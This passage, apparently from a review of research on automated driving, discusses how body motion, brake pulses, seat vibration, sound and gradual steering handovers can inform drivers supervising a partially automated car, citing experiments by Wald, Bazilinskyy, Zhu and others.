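| Relief from feedback in partial automation (1–7) | 4.43 | 5.04 | Yes |
| Mental stress when changing level (15-point scale) | 6.30 | 6.97 | Yes |
| Time to resume supervising | 8.48 s | 9.07 s | No |
| Time to resume manual driving | 5.34 s | 5.95 s | No |

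With the motion cues, drivers found the car slightly more predictable and somewhat less of a burden to supervise, but they found changing between automation levels more stressful. The cues made no significant difference to how well drivers understood their own task or how much they watched the road. The takeover times are not a good measure of performance, because Wald had told participants to wait until they felt ready.

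One eye-tracking result favours the motion. When the car was about to change lanes to the right, drivers looked first at the road, mirrors or side windows every time with the motion, and 92% of the time without it. Wald found no such difference for lane changes to the left or once a manoeuvre had begun, so the difference may be due to chance.

When Wald asked what had differed between the drives, only seven of the 47 participants described the added motion. A cue can help without people noticing it, but the small benefits in ratings could also be due to chance, because the study compared so many measures. Once Wald explained the motion, participants rated the version with it as less supportive than the version without it (5.13 against 6.26 out of 7). This is a problem for manufacturers, who could hardly sell a car that leans by itself without telling buyers.

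Motion sickness was only slightly more common with the added motion. In the second experiment, five people reported some symptoms without it and six with it. But the test was mild, because motorways have gentle bends and little stop-and-go traffic. Wald concludes that cars should use body motion when the driver is supervising and keep feedback to a minimum when the driver is free to do something else, because the movements can then be distracting.

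### Brake pulses, vibration and urgent warnings

Movements of the car's body that suit routine announcements may be too subtle for warnings. Wald describes an earlier experiment in which people drove manually and the car tilted sideways to suggest swerving around a sudden obstacle. The drivers did not brake or steer more, and 66% did not notice the movement.

A short pulse of braking would be harder to miss, even for people who are looking away or cannot hear well. Braking at 2 m/s² for 0.3 seconds takes only 0.6 m/s (1.3 mph) off the speed, but produces a clear push against the belt. But the pulse feels like the start of ordinary braking, so drivers may assume the car is dealing with the problem. It could also push a driver's foot onto the accelerator, as automatic braking did in the test-track study described earlier.

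Vibrating the seat does not change how the car moves. In one of Bazilinskyy's simulator experiments, 24 people received takeover requests by sound, vibration or both, from the left, the right or both sides. The requests alerted them, but almost everyone overtook the stationary vehicle ahead on the left, whichever side the signal came from. They may have done what drivers normally do in right-hand traffic. Across Bazilinskyy's surveys and experiments, people rated seat vibration as useful and satisfying, and beeps as useful but unpleasant.

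Wald describes a review by Burke and colleagues (2006) of 43 studies from many fields, which found that adding sound or touch to a visual signal shortened reaction times but did not reduce errors. Sound worked best when people had one task and a normal workload, and touch when they had several tasks and a high workload. A driver who has to put down a phone, understand the traffic and take hold of the wheel is closer to the second case.

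Vibration could also run continuously, for example to convey a rough or slippery road that the driver no longer feels through the wheel. Zhu and colleagues chose air instead of vibration because vibration from the engine and road can mask an artificial signal. A driver might also mistake the signal for a punctured tyre or an unbalanced wheel. An artificial vibration therefore needs a pattern that no real fault produces, which also makes it less like the natural cue it replaces.

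Designs that rely on sound alone would exclude many people, including deaf drivers. People also tend to lose high-pitched hearing first as they age, and the cruise control hiss in Bazilinskyy's truck was in the range where such loss is common. Zhu and colleagues' participants were about 23 on average and reported no hearing problems, so the results probably overstate how well surround sound would work for drivers in general.

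### Keeping the driver active instead

Artificial cues give drivers information but no practice. The alternative is to have them steer and brake from time to time, which also restores real cues and the link between action and result. Dillmann and colleagues' experiment supports this kind of regular practice. There is no comparable evidence from an urgent takeover for any of the continuous sounds, puffs of air or body movements. None of the studies by Beattie, Bazilinskyy, Zhu, Wald and their colleagues tested a cue to tyre grip or to how hard the automation was working. Drivers would need this information before taking over on a wet road or in a crosswind.

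Regular manual driving interrupts the typing or reading that Level 3 makes possible. It also requires more changes between levels, and each change can cause confusion. In Wald's second experiment, people were most certain of their task when driving by hand, averaging 14.4 on a 15-point scale. They averaged 13.9 when the car left them free to do a puzzle, and 12.7 and 12.9 in the two periods of supervision. A car that keeps its driver active therefore has to make clear what the driver is responsible for.

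A gradual handover is meant to combine the two approaches by returning control over several seconds. Its effect on the driver depends on how the car shares the steering. Suppose a steer-by-wire car adds part of the driver's command to part of its own. When the driver's share is 30%, turning the wheel 10° has the effect of a 3° turn. The driver turns further to compensate, then turns too far as the share rises to 100%. This would cause the same kind of error as Russell's change in steering ratio, except that the ratio would keep changing.

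If the car instead steers by applying torque to the steering wheel, it can reduce that torque gradually. A given steering wheel angle still turns the front wheels by the same amount, so the driver feels the torque fade while the steering response stays normal. The drivers in Russell's study adjusted at once to heavier or lighter steering, which suggests this method would cause less trouble.

Who starts the handover also matters. If the car gives control back before planned roadworks, the driver has time to feel the steering and get used to it. A driver who grabs the wheel to avoid an obstacle needs full control immediately, and any remaining torque from the automation would resist the turn.
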